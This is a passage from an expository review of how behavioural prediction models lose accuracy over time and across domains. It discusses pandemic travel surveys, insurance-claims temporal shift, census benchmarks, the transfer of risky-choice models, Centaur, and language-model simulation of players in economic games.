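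Some working habits outlasted the restrictions. Zheng, Caros and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the interactions between working from home, travel behavior*, surveyed 425 people in Greater Boston in the last months of 2021, after the state had lifted most of its rules. The share who mainly worked from home was 14%, compared with 4% before the pandemic. The share who mainly commuted by car fell from 63% to 56%, and public transport fell from 22% to 20%. These figures imply that the split among people who still commuted barely changed, with about 65% travelling by car and 23% by public transport in both periods. A model of how commuters travel might therefore have stayed accurate for average shares while badly overestimating the number of commuters. But after accounting for individual circumstances in their models, Zheng and colleagues concluded that people had become more likely to commute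 by car. The respondents were recalling their earlier habits, and a few months is a short time in which to judge whether a change will last.

### Who changed how they travelled

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. *Estimating Heterogeneity in Travel Mode Choice Shifts with Causal Forests* (Chauhan, Ghadimi and Liu Gaara, 2026) compared 802,935 trips by adults in the 2017 and 2022 US National Household Travel Surveys. Its causal forest divides trips into groups that are alike in distance, income, age and other recorded features, subtracts each group's 2017 share of trips by car from its 2022 share, and averages the results over many divisions. This estimates a change in P(Y|X), whereas the raw difference between the surveys also includes changes in P(X).

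The share of trips made by car rose by an estimated 1.86 percentage points, while the shares made on foot and by public transport fell by 1.57 and 0.38 points. The raw increase for cars was 2.56 points, so a different mix of people and trips would account for about 0.7 points of it. But an ordinary regression that adjusted for recorded features gave an increase of 2.61 points, so the size of this correction depends on the method.

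Travel changed most on trips of up to a mile, where driving rose by 7.06 points and walking fell by 7.85. These trips made up only 19% of the data, but they account for about 1.4 points of the 1.86-point overall rise in driving and nearly all of the decline in walking. Driving rose by 2.55 points for women and 1.04 for men. It rose by 3.06 points in households with incomes above $200,000 and by about 2.4 points for people aged 30 to 65, but people over 65 hardly changed. In households without a car, public transport use fell by 2.71 points. A model fitted in 2017 could therefore have remained accurate for older travellers while becoming inaccurate for short trips.

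These estimates are less certain than they appear. Only 3.24% of the trips, about 26,000, come from 2022. Chauhan and colleagues report a standard error of 0.01 percentage points for the average change. But if each of 26,000 independent trips had a 90% chance of being by car, the share of 2022 trips made by car would alone have a standard error of about 0.19 points. The reported figure therefore seems to leave out most of the sampling error. The problem is worse in small groups. The largest fall in public transport use, 21 points, comes from 126 trips of one to five miles by high-income households without a car. If 3.24% of those trips also date from 2022, the 2022 estimate for this group is based on about four trips.

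### Why two survey years cannot isolate the pandemic

Chauhan and colleagues interpret the changes as effects of the pandemic. This requires that no unrecorded factor affects travel and also differs between 2017 and 2022, which they acknowledge may be their most demanding assumption. Five years separate the surveys, and the pandemic had begun only in the third. The difference between them can be written as

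change from 2017 to 2022 = 5g + e + o,

where g is the yearly trend that would have continued anyway, e is the effect of the pandemic, and o is the effect of other events, such as a rise in fuel prices. Two surveys give only the total. If driving had already been gaining 0.2 points a year, the trend would explain 1 of the 1.86 points. If it had been losing 0.2 points a year, the pandemic and other events would have added 2.86. A larger sample would measure the total more precisely without showing which of these is right.

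Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate of the pandemic's effect less accurate if the pandemic also changed those variables. Suppose someone bought a car to avoid crowded trains and now drives to work. Comparing people with the same number of cars leaves out this switch to driving, although the pandemic caused it. Chauhan and colleagues recognise this problem for income and car ownership. It also applies to trip distance, since someone who works from home may replace a long commute with a short drive to the shops.

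The 2022 survey also covers only one year. If driving peaked in 2021 and was falling back, the 2022 figures would reflect a temporary stage of the recovery, and only later surveys could show where driving settled. Surveys from before 2017 would help to estimate the trend, and repeated interviews with the same people would show who bought a car before starting to drive more.

Monthly data would narrow the possible causes further, because a jump in March 2020 is hard to attribute to a slow trend. Other events can still fall in the same months. In the forecasting tournaments, bias against African Americans was among the hardest measures to predict in May and became much easier to predict by November. The Forecasting Collaborative tentatively suggests that the killing of George Floyd and the movement that followed had changed racial attitudes soon after the first tournament began.

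## Population and health records: why later years are a harder test than held-out people

The pandemic changed behaviour within weeks, but most changes in how people live are slower. Large surveys and insurance records cover millions of people over many years, so researchers can use them to measure how much accuracy a model loses in ordinary years as well as in a crisis. The measured loss depends on which data researchers hold out.

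### Two ways to hold out data

Suppose a researcher has patient records from 2015 to 2020 and wants to predict who will have a colonoscopy in the next three months. With a random split, she trains a model on four-fifths of the patients, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. With a time split, she trains the model on records from 2015 to 2019 and tests it on records from 2020. The random split measures how well the model works for new people in the same years, while the time split measures how well it works later, when people will actually use it.

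The two scores are hard to compare, because patients in 2020 may be harder to predict whatever the model. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, solve this problem by testing two models on the same data. One model, f_t, learns from year t, and the other, f_(t−1), learns from the year before. Let φ_t be the accuracy of a model on held-out data from year t. Temporal shift has occurred if

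φ_t(f_t) − φ_t(f_(t−1)) > 0.

The first term is the score from a random split within year t, and the second is the score from a time split. The difference is how much the random split overstates how well last year's model works now. Nobody could have used f_t during year t, because its training data include outcomes from that year.

### Why later years are harder

A random test set is a sample from the population the model learned from, so the standard error of the model's accuracy is easy to calculate. If a model is right for 80% of a million held-out people, the standard error is 0.04 percentage points. This doesn't measure how much accuracy might change next year, because nobody can sample future years.

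A random split also lets the model learn from the period it is tested on. For example, Ji and colleagues report that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the share who had one in the next three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019. A model trained on some of the 2019 patients learns the new rate and can apply it to the rest, while a model trained on 2018 data still predicts a rate close to the old one.

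Many causes can also change at once. Ji and colleagues found 781 recorded features whose frequency differed between 2019 and 2020. Visits to doctors' offices and routine screening fell, while remote consultations rose. Claims for diabetes fell, but prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose, which suggests that people were as ill as before and had stopped going to routine appointments. Someone repairing the 2019 model would have to work out which of these changes mattered. This problem doesn't arise with a random split, because the changes affect the training and test data alike.

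Outcomes also arrive late. A hospital has to wait three months to learn which patients had a colonoscopy in that time, and a college has to wait a year to learn which new students came back. So the newest complete training data are out of date by the time the model makes its first prediction. A random split of old records doesn't reflect this delay because all the outcomes are already known.

Finally, a shock that affects everybody is a single event, however many people it touches. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from year to year with variance τ², and that σ²/n is the sampling variance from testing n people in one year. If the years are independent, the average accuracy over T years has variance

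τ²/T + σ²/(nT).

Testing more people reduces only the second term. If accuracy typically varies by 3 points from year to year, a test on a million people in one year measures that year's accuracy to within a fraction of a point. But as an estimate of the model's long-run accuracy, the result still has a standard error of about 3 points. Halving that error would take four years of data.

### Small losses in census data

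In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey, into five prediction tasks. Their software package, folktables, provides data for each task from 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets per task. The table gives accuracy on national data from 2018, with a random split.

| Task | Always guessing the commoner answer | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
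|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| Same address a year ago | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Employed | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

Moving house is the clearest example of a choice among these tasks, and it is hard to predict. Ding and colleagues limited the task to people aged 18 to 35 because more than 90% of the general population had stayed at the same address. Even so, the best model beat a constant guess by only 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy could therefore stay near 74% for years even if everything the model had learned about movers became useless. The survey also records people's circumstances after any move, so the task tests whether a model can recognise recent movers, which may be easier than forecasting who will move.

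Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on national data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with behaviour, because the threshold stayed the same while pay rose. In 1994 about 24% of individuals earned more than $50,000, compared with about 37% in the 2018 data, although the two samples were selected differently. A person with the same job, age and working hours therefore became more likely to cross the threshold, which looks like concept shift in the data.

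Differences between states were much larger than differences between years, and Ding and colleagues left the reason open. *Explanation Shift* (2023) reports a similar pattern. It trains an income model on California data from 2014, then compares how the model uses its inputs in different datasets. Of the 2018 datasets tested, California's was the most like the training data. But 2014 to 2018 is a mild test of the effect of time, because the economy grew throughout and there was no pandemic.

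Most other research with these data also concerns place. In WhyShift, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that found concept shift to be the most common kind, methods that worked under covariate shift did not reliably work under concept shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* found mainly concept shift in 7,650 tests of models trained in one state and applied in another, a third of them on moving house. *ShapShift* (2026) draws random pairs from the 255 combinations of state and year, but fewer than 2% of all possible pairs are the same state in two different years. A model that fails in another state may still work in its own state a year later, so these results are weak evidence about temporal shift.

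### Wild-Time and its hospital patients

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assembles five datasets for studying gradual change over time. It is often cited for a fall in accuracy from 97.99% to 79.50% in a model trained to classify American high-school students by sex from yearbook photographs. The model was trained on photographs from 1930 to 1970, and the 79.50% is its accuracy on those from 1971 to 2013. Hairstyles and other fashions changed, but the model was not predicting anyone's choices. Accuracy also did not fall steadily, since models did better on photographs from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86.

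The task closest to behaviour is predicting which patients will return to hospital within 15 days. The model was trained on diagnosis and treatment codes from admissions to one American hospital in 2008–13. It was right for 73.0% of a random held-out sample of admissions from those years and 61.3% of admissions in 2014–19. The gap of almost 12 points is the extra difficulty of the later years. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was about 3 points for each figure. Readmission depends on doctors' decisions as well as patients', and changes in how staff assign codes could explain part of the fall.

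*Wild-Time* uses two kinds of time split. The fixed test trains a model on everything up to one date and then leaves it alone, as in the figures above. The streaming test updates the model at every date and scores it on the next K periods. If R(t, j) is the accuracy in period j of a model trained up to period t, the streaming score is

(1/(T × K)) × Σ_t Σ_(j=t+1 to t+K) R(t, j),

where T is the number of dates at which the model is updated. Both tests also report the worst period, which an average can hide.

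The two tests can give different impressions of the same decline. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in its training year and loses 2 points each year after that. In a fixed test over the next six years, its average accuracy is 73%. If its owner retrains it every year and tests it only on the following year, the streaming score is 78%. The fixed test suits a model that nobody will maintain, and the streaming test suits one that its owners update regularly.

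Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 alternatives, many of them designed to cope with distribution shift, and found none that was consistently better. In predicting readmission, the four methods that learned from the periods in order did somewhat better, scoring 62% to 66% compared with 61% for ordinary training. Learning in order tends to give more weight to the latest period.

These results cannot show how often accuracy falls with time, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets in which it fell substantially. The abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the six drops listed for ordinary training average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores.

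### A thousand predictions from insurance claims

The study by Ji and colleagues gives a better idea of how common harmful shifts are, because they chose outcomes by frequency. They used a health insurer's claims for more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The outcomes were 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure. Each model used data from a patient's previous 30 days to predict whether one of these would occur in the next three months. Comparing successive years for each outcome gave 1,010 tasks.

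Ji and colleagues counted a task as having a harmful shift if the current year's model beat the previous year's by more than 0.01 in AUROC and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. They detected such a shift in 98 of 1,010 tasks (9.7%).

Of the 98 shifts, 62 were in 2020. The totals imply that 242 tasks concerned that year, so about a quarter of them shifted, compared with fewer than 5% of tasks for earlier years. Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 were in laboratory results and only four were in diagnoses or procedures. Some of the laboratory shifts were changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, for instance, laboratories switched to a new formula for kidney function, whose results had separate codes. A model trained to predict a low result under the old code was marked wrong when the same result appeared under the new one. After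 Ji and colleagues merged the six codes, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data.

Before the pandemic, predictions of diagnoses and procedures were mostly stable from one year to the next, but small annual losses can accumulate. A model that fell behind by 0.008 every year would pass each annual comparison and could be 0.04 behind after five years, though the study did not test models that old.

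It also found that 93.0% of the tasks had at least one group of patients for whom the old model was worse. But the algorithm searched for patients whom the old model predicted poorly, and two models that differ at all will often each be better for some patients. The algorithm could also use the outcome to define a group, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer. Finding such a group can help explain a shift afterwards, but a doctor could not use it to decide in advance whose predictions to distrust.

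Many benchmarks instead compare one model's accuracy in its training year with its accuracy a year later. When Ji and colleagues tried this, they found 72 tasks where accuracy fell, only 37 of which were among their 98. For one blood-clotting test, the 2017 model did worse in 2018, but a new model did no better, so retraining would not have helped. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, so its score alone would have suggested that nothing was wrong, yet a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. The share of patients who had the procedure had dropped from 1.2% to 0.8%.

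### When older data hurt

A common response to temporal shift is to retrain the model on recent data, which means deciding how many earlier years to keep. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) began by studying this choice in a simulation with 50 periods of 5,000 people each. They trained a logistic regression on windows that reached progressively further back and tested it on the last period. Without any shift, older data helped a little at first and then made no difference. With concept shift, accuracy held for a while and then declined as the window grew. With covariate shift alone, accuracy stayed level. But the model had the same mathematical form as the rule that generated the data, which makes covariate shift unusually harmless.

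They then used records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in one southern American state between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted which students would enrol again the following autumn. They tested every model on students who entered in 2021, using training data that always ended in 2020 but began in different years. Adding students from earlier years improved accuracy steadily but modestly at some colleges and made almost no difference at others. At the rest, accuracy rose at first and then fell as earlier years were added.

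Why older data should help one college and harm another is easier to see with a simple average. Suppose a college estimates what share of its students will return, using last year's students and an equal number from an earlier year. Last year's true rate still applies, but the earlier rate differed from it by d. If v is the sampling variance of one year's estimate and w is the weight on the earlier year, the expected squared error is

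w²d² + (w² + (1 − w)²)v,

which is smallest when w = v/(d² + 2v). Let d be 5 percentage points and the return rate about 50%. With 100 students a year, the standard error of one year's estimate is also 5 points, and the best weight on the earlier year is one-third. With 10,000 students, the standard error is 0.5 points and the best weight is about 1%. Weighting the two years equally would reduce the small college's squared error by a quarter but make the large college's about 25 times as big.

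The results from the colleges fit this explanation. Yao, Tang and colleagues found no significant link between concept shift and accuracy across all the training sets. In the largest third of the sets, however, accuracy was clearly lower where there was more concept shift. Large datasets have little sampling noise, so older records do little to reduce it, and the harm from their outdated patterns is easier to detect.

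However, all 23 colleges were tested on students who entered in 2021, during the pandemic. Those students may have been unusually unlike the 2012 entrants, which would make older data look less useful than they normally are. A sample of more than a million students does not solve this problem. Repeating the test with 2016, 2017 and 2018 as the final year would show whether accuracy still fell at the same colleges.

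### Giving older data less weight

A training window gives every year inside it full weight and every earlier year none. The owner can instead let the weight decline with age. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive suitable weights with a method they call RIDER. The model minimises

Σ_k β_k × (average loss on data from k periods ago),

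where the weights β_k add up to one. Jeong and colleagues assume that each period is a random distortion of a common population. A factor W^t says how much more or less common a given kind of case is in period t than in that population. With data up to period T, the expected extra error in the next period is proportional to

E[(W^(T+1) − Σ_k β_k W^(T+1−k))²] + Σ_k β_k² r_(T+1−k),

where r_t becomes smaller as the number of people in period t grows. The first term measures how much the next period differs from the weighted past. The second is sampling noise. With enough people the noise disappears, but the first term remains, for the same reason that a million people tested in one year still represent only one year.

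Three familiar practices turn out to be special cases:

- If sampling noise is much larger than the shifts, the best choice is to pool all the data.
- If the shifts are much larger and each period depends directly only on the one before, the latest period gets extra weight and the others share the rest equally.
- If part of each shock also reverses in the following period, the best weights decline exponentially with age.

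Exponential weights are usually described by their half-life. With a half-life of nine weeks, data from ten weeks ago count half as much as last week's. RIDER can mix all three patterns and set the proportions by testing different mixes on past data.

Jeong and colleagues applied the method to the last step of 11 models for the yearbook photographs. Accuracy rose for ten, sometimes only slightly. For the model with ordinary training, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. They also predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock-market indices between 2006 and 2012, updating the model every week. RIDER did better than both equal weights and a model trained only on the last ten weeks, but no better than ordinary exponential weights. Weighting data by a simple half-life may therefore be enough where change is gradual. Neither test involved predicting the choices of individuals.

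The theory assumes that the similarity between two periods depends only on how far apart they are in time. Jeong and colleagues intend it for the irregular changes that remain after a forecaster has allowed for trends, seasons and identifiable breaks. It does not suit the end of a temporary break, as in the earlier clinic example, because any rule that gives older data less weight would favour the records from the break.

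## Laboratory choices: accuracy when the task or the rules change

Many things change at once between one year's records and the next, so it is hard to tell which change made a model fail. In a laboratory, the investigator decides what changes. She can offer the same lotteries to new people, offer new lotteries to similar people, or alter one rule of a game, and then check how well a model fitted to the original choices predicts the new ones. Laboratory tasks are also easy to record in full. For example, X can describe a simple lottery completely with two prizes and a probability, although much about the person stays unrecorded.

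Flexible models do well in such experiments. Liang (2025) writes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning algorithms can now predict bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models. But the model that predicts best on data from one source may not do so on data from another.

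### Three measures of transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, call each source of data a domain. A domain might be a city, a year or the participants in one experiment. Let e(f, S) be the average loss of a prediction rule f on a sample S. A method fits the rule f_old to data from one domain, and S_new is a sample from another. If the same method had learned from S_new instead, it would have produced the rule f_new. The measures are

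- transfer error = e(f_old, S_new),
- normalised transfer error = e(f_old, S_new) / (the lowest error on S_new that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to S_new), and
- transfer deterioration = e(f_old, S_new) / e(f_new, S_new).

Transfer error is in the units of the loss, so it depends on how predictable people are in the new domain. Normalised transfer error adjusts for this by dividing by the best score possible there. Transfer deterioration compares a method only with itself, so it indicates how much retraining would help.

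The measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A has an error of 10 in the new domain, with or without retraining there. Model B has an error of 6, which retraining would cut to 3, the lowest of any method. B is better on transfer error (6 against 10) and on normalised transfer error (2 against 3.3). A is better on transfer deterioration (1 against 2), but only because its predictions are just as bad after retraining.

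Both ratios here divide by the retrained rule's error on the same data used to fit it. That error is lower than it would be on new people, so the ratios somewhat exaggerate how much accuracy is lost in transfer. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison between last year's and this year's medical models, but they scored both on held-out patients.

### A forecast interval for the next domain

One transfer error is a poor predictor of another, because some pairs of domains are much more alike than others. An analyst with data from 44 domains can fit a model to each one and test it on the other 43, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors. Andrews and colleagues use these errors to build a forecast interval for the transfer error in an unobserved domain.

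Take the value that 95% of the 1,892 errors fall below. Adding the unobserved domain would raise the number of pairs to 45 × 44 = 1,980, and 95.6% of these do not involve it. At least 0.95 × 95.6% = 90.8% of all the errors must therefore lie below the value, wherever the unknown ones fall. If the new domain comes from the same population of domains as the others, the analyst's own pair is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. Its error then has at least a 90.8% chance of lying below the value. A lower bound found in the same way leaves up to 9.2% on the other side, so the interval between the two has at least an 81% chance of containing the new error. In general, with n domains, r of them used for training, and a proportion τ in place of 95%, the guarantee is

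2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1.

Adding people to each domain would improve the fitted models, but the guarantee would get stronger only with more domains. A single year of data limits estimates of long-run accuracy in the same way, however many people it covers.

The guarantee also assumes that the new domain comes from the same population as the old ones. If it comes from a different population, where the probability of any given sample may be multiplied or divided by up to Γ, the n + 1 in the formula becomes n + Γ². With 44 domains, the guarantee falls from 81% to 70% if Γ is 2 and to 54% if Γ is 3.

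A new policy is a special domain, because records from before and after a reform are not interchangeable. Andrews and colleagues note that the method still works if the analyst has many before-and-after pairs and the next pair is like the others. Forecasts for 40 cities that each opened a railway would allow such an interval, but the BART forecast is only one pair and does not.

### What a lottery is worth

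Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to certainty equivalents, where a certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount of money that a person considers as good as a given lottery. Their data came from 44 subject pools (groups of participants) in 14 economics papers, with 72 to 8,906 observations per pool. One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country.

They compared two economic theories with two flexible models. In expected utility theory, a person turns each prize into a level of satisfaction and averages these levels using the true probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory allows people to distort the probabilities as well. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and otherwise a smaller prize z₂, its value is

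w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂), with w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

For gains, v(z) = z^α, and losses have a separate exponent, β. The predicted certainty equivalent is the certain amount whose v equals the lottery's value. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 1% chance is weighted as about 9%, which would explain why someone pays well over a dollar for a 1% chance of winning $100. The theory has four parameters, and this version of expected utility has one. The flexible models were a random forest and a kernel regression, which predicts mainly from lotteries similar to the one in question.

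When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested within the same pool, both flexible models had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was only 1.06 times that of the random forest, while expected utility's was 1.21 times.

The models' ranking changed across pools. The 81% forecast interval for normalised transfer error was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both came within about 2% of the best achievable error in favourable cases, but the random forest did far worse in bad ones. Its error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower. An analyst who chose the random forest for its 6% advantage within a pool would therefore risk a much larger loss of accuracy in another.

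The gap shrank when the models learned from three pools instead of one. The gap remained when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 papers as a single domain, so the 30 pools that came from one paper do not explain it.

### The same lotteries or different ones

Most of these pools differed in both their participants and their lotteries. The 30 countries make it possible to separate the two differences, because participants in 29 of them valued the same 27 lotteries and participants in the other valued 23 of these. When Andrews and colleagues transferred models only among these countries, the methods' forecast intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable. The two ratios still differed slightly between methods, but by less than in the full data.

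A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why the lotteries matter. One person values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility reproduces this if satisfaction equals the prize raised to the power 0.58. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts $3 for every lottery. If a person in another country values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But suppose someone values a different lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise $10, at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.90, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smaller prize.

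If new people value the same lottery differently, that is concept shift. Theory doesn't help with it, because neither model has any information about the new people's tastes. A change to new lotteries is covariate shift. A theory can help here because it specifies how the value of one lottery relates to the value of another, whereas the random forest has to learn this from examples that may not exist.

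Andrews and colleagues checked this explanation by predicting the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from the features of the lotteries, without using the answers. The squared error of their predictions was 70% below that of the best constant guess. One especially informative feature was whether the prizes varied across the training lotteries. In three pools, every training lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these pools, the random forest's error averaged 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for all other training pools.

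The random forest's flexibility does not seem to be the problem. Prospect theory is also flexible, because its four parameters can approximate many ways of valuing a two-prize lottery. The random forest also did about as well as prospect theory when only the people changed, which is when having learned the quirks of one group should have hurt it most.

Theory has an advantage only when it is right about how situations relate. In the travel data described earlier, ordinary logit extrapolated well to very short trips but badly to very long ones. Researchers have tested theories of risky choice on simple lotteries for decades, so these theories may be unusually good at this kind of extrapolation.

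### From one large dataset to another

If a model was trained on too narrow a set of gambles, one remedy is to collect choices between many more. Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on choices13k, an online dataset of choices between thousands of pairs of gambles, and the networks predicted these choices better than earlier theories did. Thomas and colleagues (2024) then compared models trained on this dataset with models trained on others and found evidence of bias in the data. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the choices in choices13k were closer to an even split than they should have been.

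Thomas and colleagues suspected that online participants chose more randomly than laboratory participants. They added a model of random choice to a network trained on laboratory data. The combined model predicted the online data better than any other model that had not been trained on that data.

In its simplest form, the correction mixes the laboratory prediction with random choice between the two gambles. If 95% of people choose the better gamble in the laboratory and a fifth of online answers are random, the online share should be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. A network trained only on the online data would predict 86%, as if that share reflected only how people weigh risks. Applied to attentive people, it would be wrong by 9 points even on gambles in its training data. Adding more gambles would not fix this, because the error comes from a change in how carefully people answered, which no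 dataset recorded.

### Centaur and 160 experiments

A more ambitious version of the same remedy is to train one model on many different tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. The tasks include gambling, memory, learning categories and planning. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, by continuing its training on this text. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the number in the original model, and trained these only to predict people's responses.

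The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices in the session. Binz and colleagues tested it on the 10% of participants they had held out. They then tested it on experiments that were not in the training data:

- *A new story.* In one well-known task, people choose spaceships that take them to planets in search of treasure. The altered version uses magic carpets.
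- *A new structure.* People choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, as if among slot machines. The new task, Maggie's farm, has three options, whereas the task it extends has two.
- *A new domain.* People answer logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from the training data.

The next table converts their average log-likelihoods into typical probabilities, as for the travel models. Figures are comparable only within a row.

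| Test | Centaur | Llama, not fine-tuned | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur did best in every row. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues also report that it predicted well in six further kinds of task outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games, where smaller models and models without fine-tuning were less consistent.

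It is less clear how far these tests took Centaur from its training data. The magic carpets change the wording of a task whose structure was already in the data. Maggie's farm is the only task with exactly three options, but the training data also contained similar tasks with more than three, so three was within the range Centaur had learned from. The specialised model was a weak baseline on Maggie's farm, since its 38% is barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. Llama did much better than the specialised model without any training on these experiments.

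The logic test is the furthest from the training data, and its result is hard to interpret. Questions in the law school test normally have five possible answers. If the experiment kept that format, a model that gave each answer a 20% probability would have done slightly better than Centaur and clearly better than Llama. In that case, fine-tuning may have made Llama less overconfident without teaching it much about how people reason. Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to compare with, because they could not see how to build one from unrelated tasks.

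Nine kinds of new task is also a small sample. They were not drawn at random from all the tasks someone might care about, and even if they had been, there would be a one in ten chance that accuracy on the next task would be lower than on any of the nine. Llama's pretraining data may have included reports of some of these published experiments.

Centaur's access to earlier choices makes prediction easier too. Someone who has pressed the same button ten times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without using any information about the task. Binz and colleagues therefore ran a harder test in three tasks, in which Centaur had to build on its own simulated choices instead of people's real ones. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the spaceship task, its simulated players varied as people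 do, with some repeating choices that had been rewarded, some planning ahead, and some doing both. These results make it unlikely that Centaur merely copies the last choice. A persistence baseline in each of the new tasks would have shown how much of its accuracy depends on such copying.

### Does accurate prediction make it a theory of the mind?

Critics have focused on what Centaur's accuracy means. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues offer the model as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, reasoning that a model that replicates behaviour probably shares something with the mechanisms behind it. That inference is open to doubt, because two models can predict behaviour about equally well yet imply different preferences, as the two dynamic programming models of retirement did.

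Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could predict response times and brain scans. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, and a statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty explained 58% of the variation in response times, compared with 40% using Llama's and 38% using that of the specialised models. These statistical models also allowed for differences between people, so Centaur's uncertainty accounts for only part of the 58%. Centaur's internal states also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although it had no training on brain data. This is evidence that fine-tuning brought Centaur closer to people in ways it wasn't trained for. The results don't identify a mechanism, however, because any model that captures how hard a choice is would predict response times fairly well.

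In their abstract, Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory, and they recommend it as a guide for developing theories. A forecaster can accept the second, more modest claim without deciding on the first. The mechanism matters for forecasting only if it affects accuracy under new conditions. Testing the model on many more altered tasks, and comparing it with a simple baseline on each, would give better evidence on this.

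### Describing people to a model

Training changed Centaur's parameters. Another approach, which needs less computation, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a description of the people it should imitate. The difficulty is knowing which facts about people will still be useful once the rules have changed.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested predictions of behaviour in three kinds of game that people had played for money. For each kind, they used data from some versions of the game to predict how other people played under different rules.

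- *Public goods (616 games).* In each round, players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared account that benefits the group. The versions differ in 14 ways, such as group size, the return on the account, and whether players can punish each other. The outcome is how close the group came to the earnings of full cooperation.
- *Bargaining (144 games).* Three players trade chips whose values are private. The models learned from games with two or three types of chip, and the test games had four. The outcome is the share of the possible gains from trade that players achieved.
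- *Money requests (1,480 versions).* In the classic version, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. The versions vary the permitted amounts and the bonus rule. The outcome is the amount requested, relative to the permitted range.

Na and colleagues took candidate traits from earlier research: 30 for the public goods game, 20 for the bargaining game and seven for the money request game. One language model read the records of past games and gave each player a profile, made up of scores from 0 to 10 on every trait for which there was direct evidence. Another language model then played the game as each simulated player, with a sampled profile in its instructions. To choose traits, Na and colleagues first found the single trait that brought simulated outcomes closest to human ones in the learning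 data. They added more traits only while every comparison improved, and stopped at two traits in all three games.

They compared whole distributions of outcomes, since the new players were different people and nobody could match them one to one. Let D be the average distance by which simulated outcomes would have to move to reproduce the human distribution. The score is

100 × (D_reference − D) / (D_reference − D_human),

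where D_reference is the distance for an uninformed guess, such as random play, and D_human is the typical distance between two samples of people. If these are 0.30 and 0.05, a simulation at a distance of 0.10 scores 80. A score of 100 is as good as another group of people, and a negative score is worse than the uninformed guess.

| Description given to the model | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
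|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected trait | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two selected traits | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All traits with evidence | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The general-purpose personas, which came from existing collections of demographic and survey descriptions, all did worse than one well-chosen trait. In public goods games, that trait was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. In bargaining games, it was the tendency to propose trades of many chips at once, and in money request games, it was sensitivity to the payoffs.

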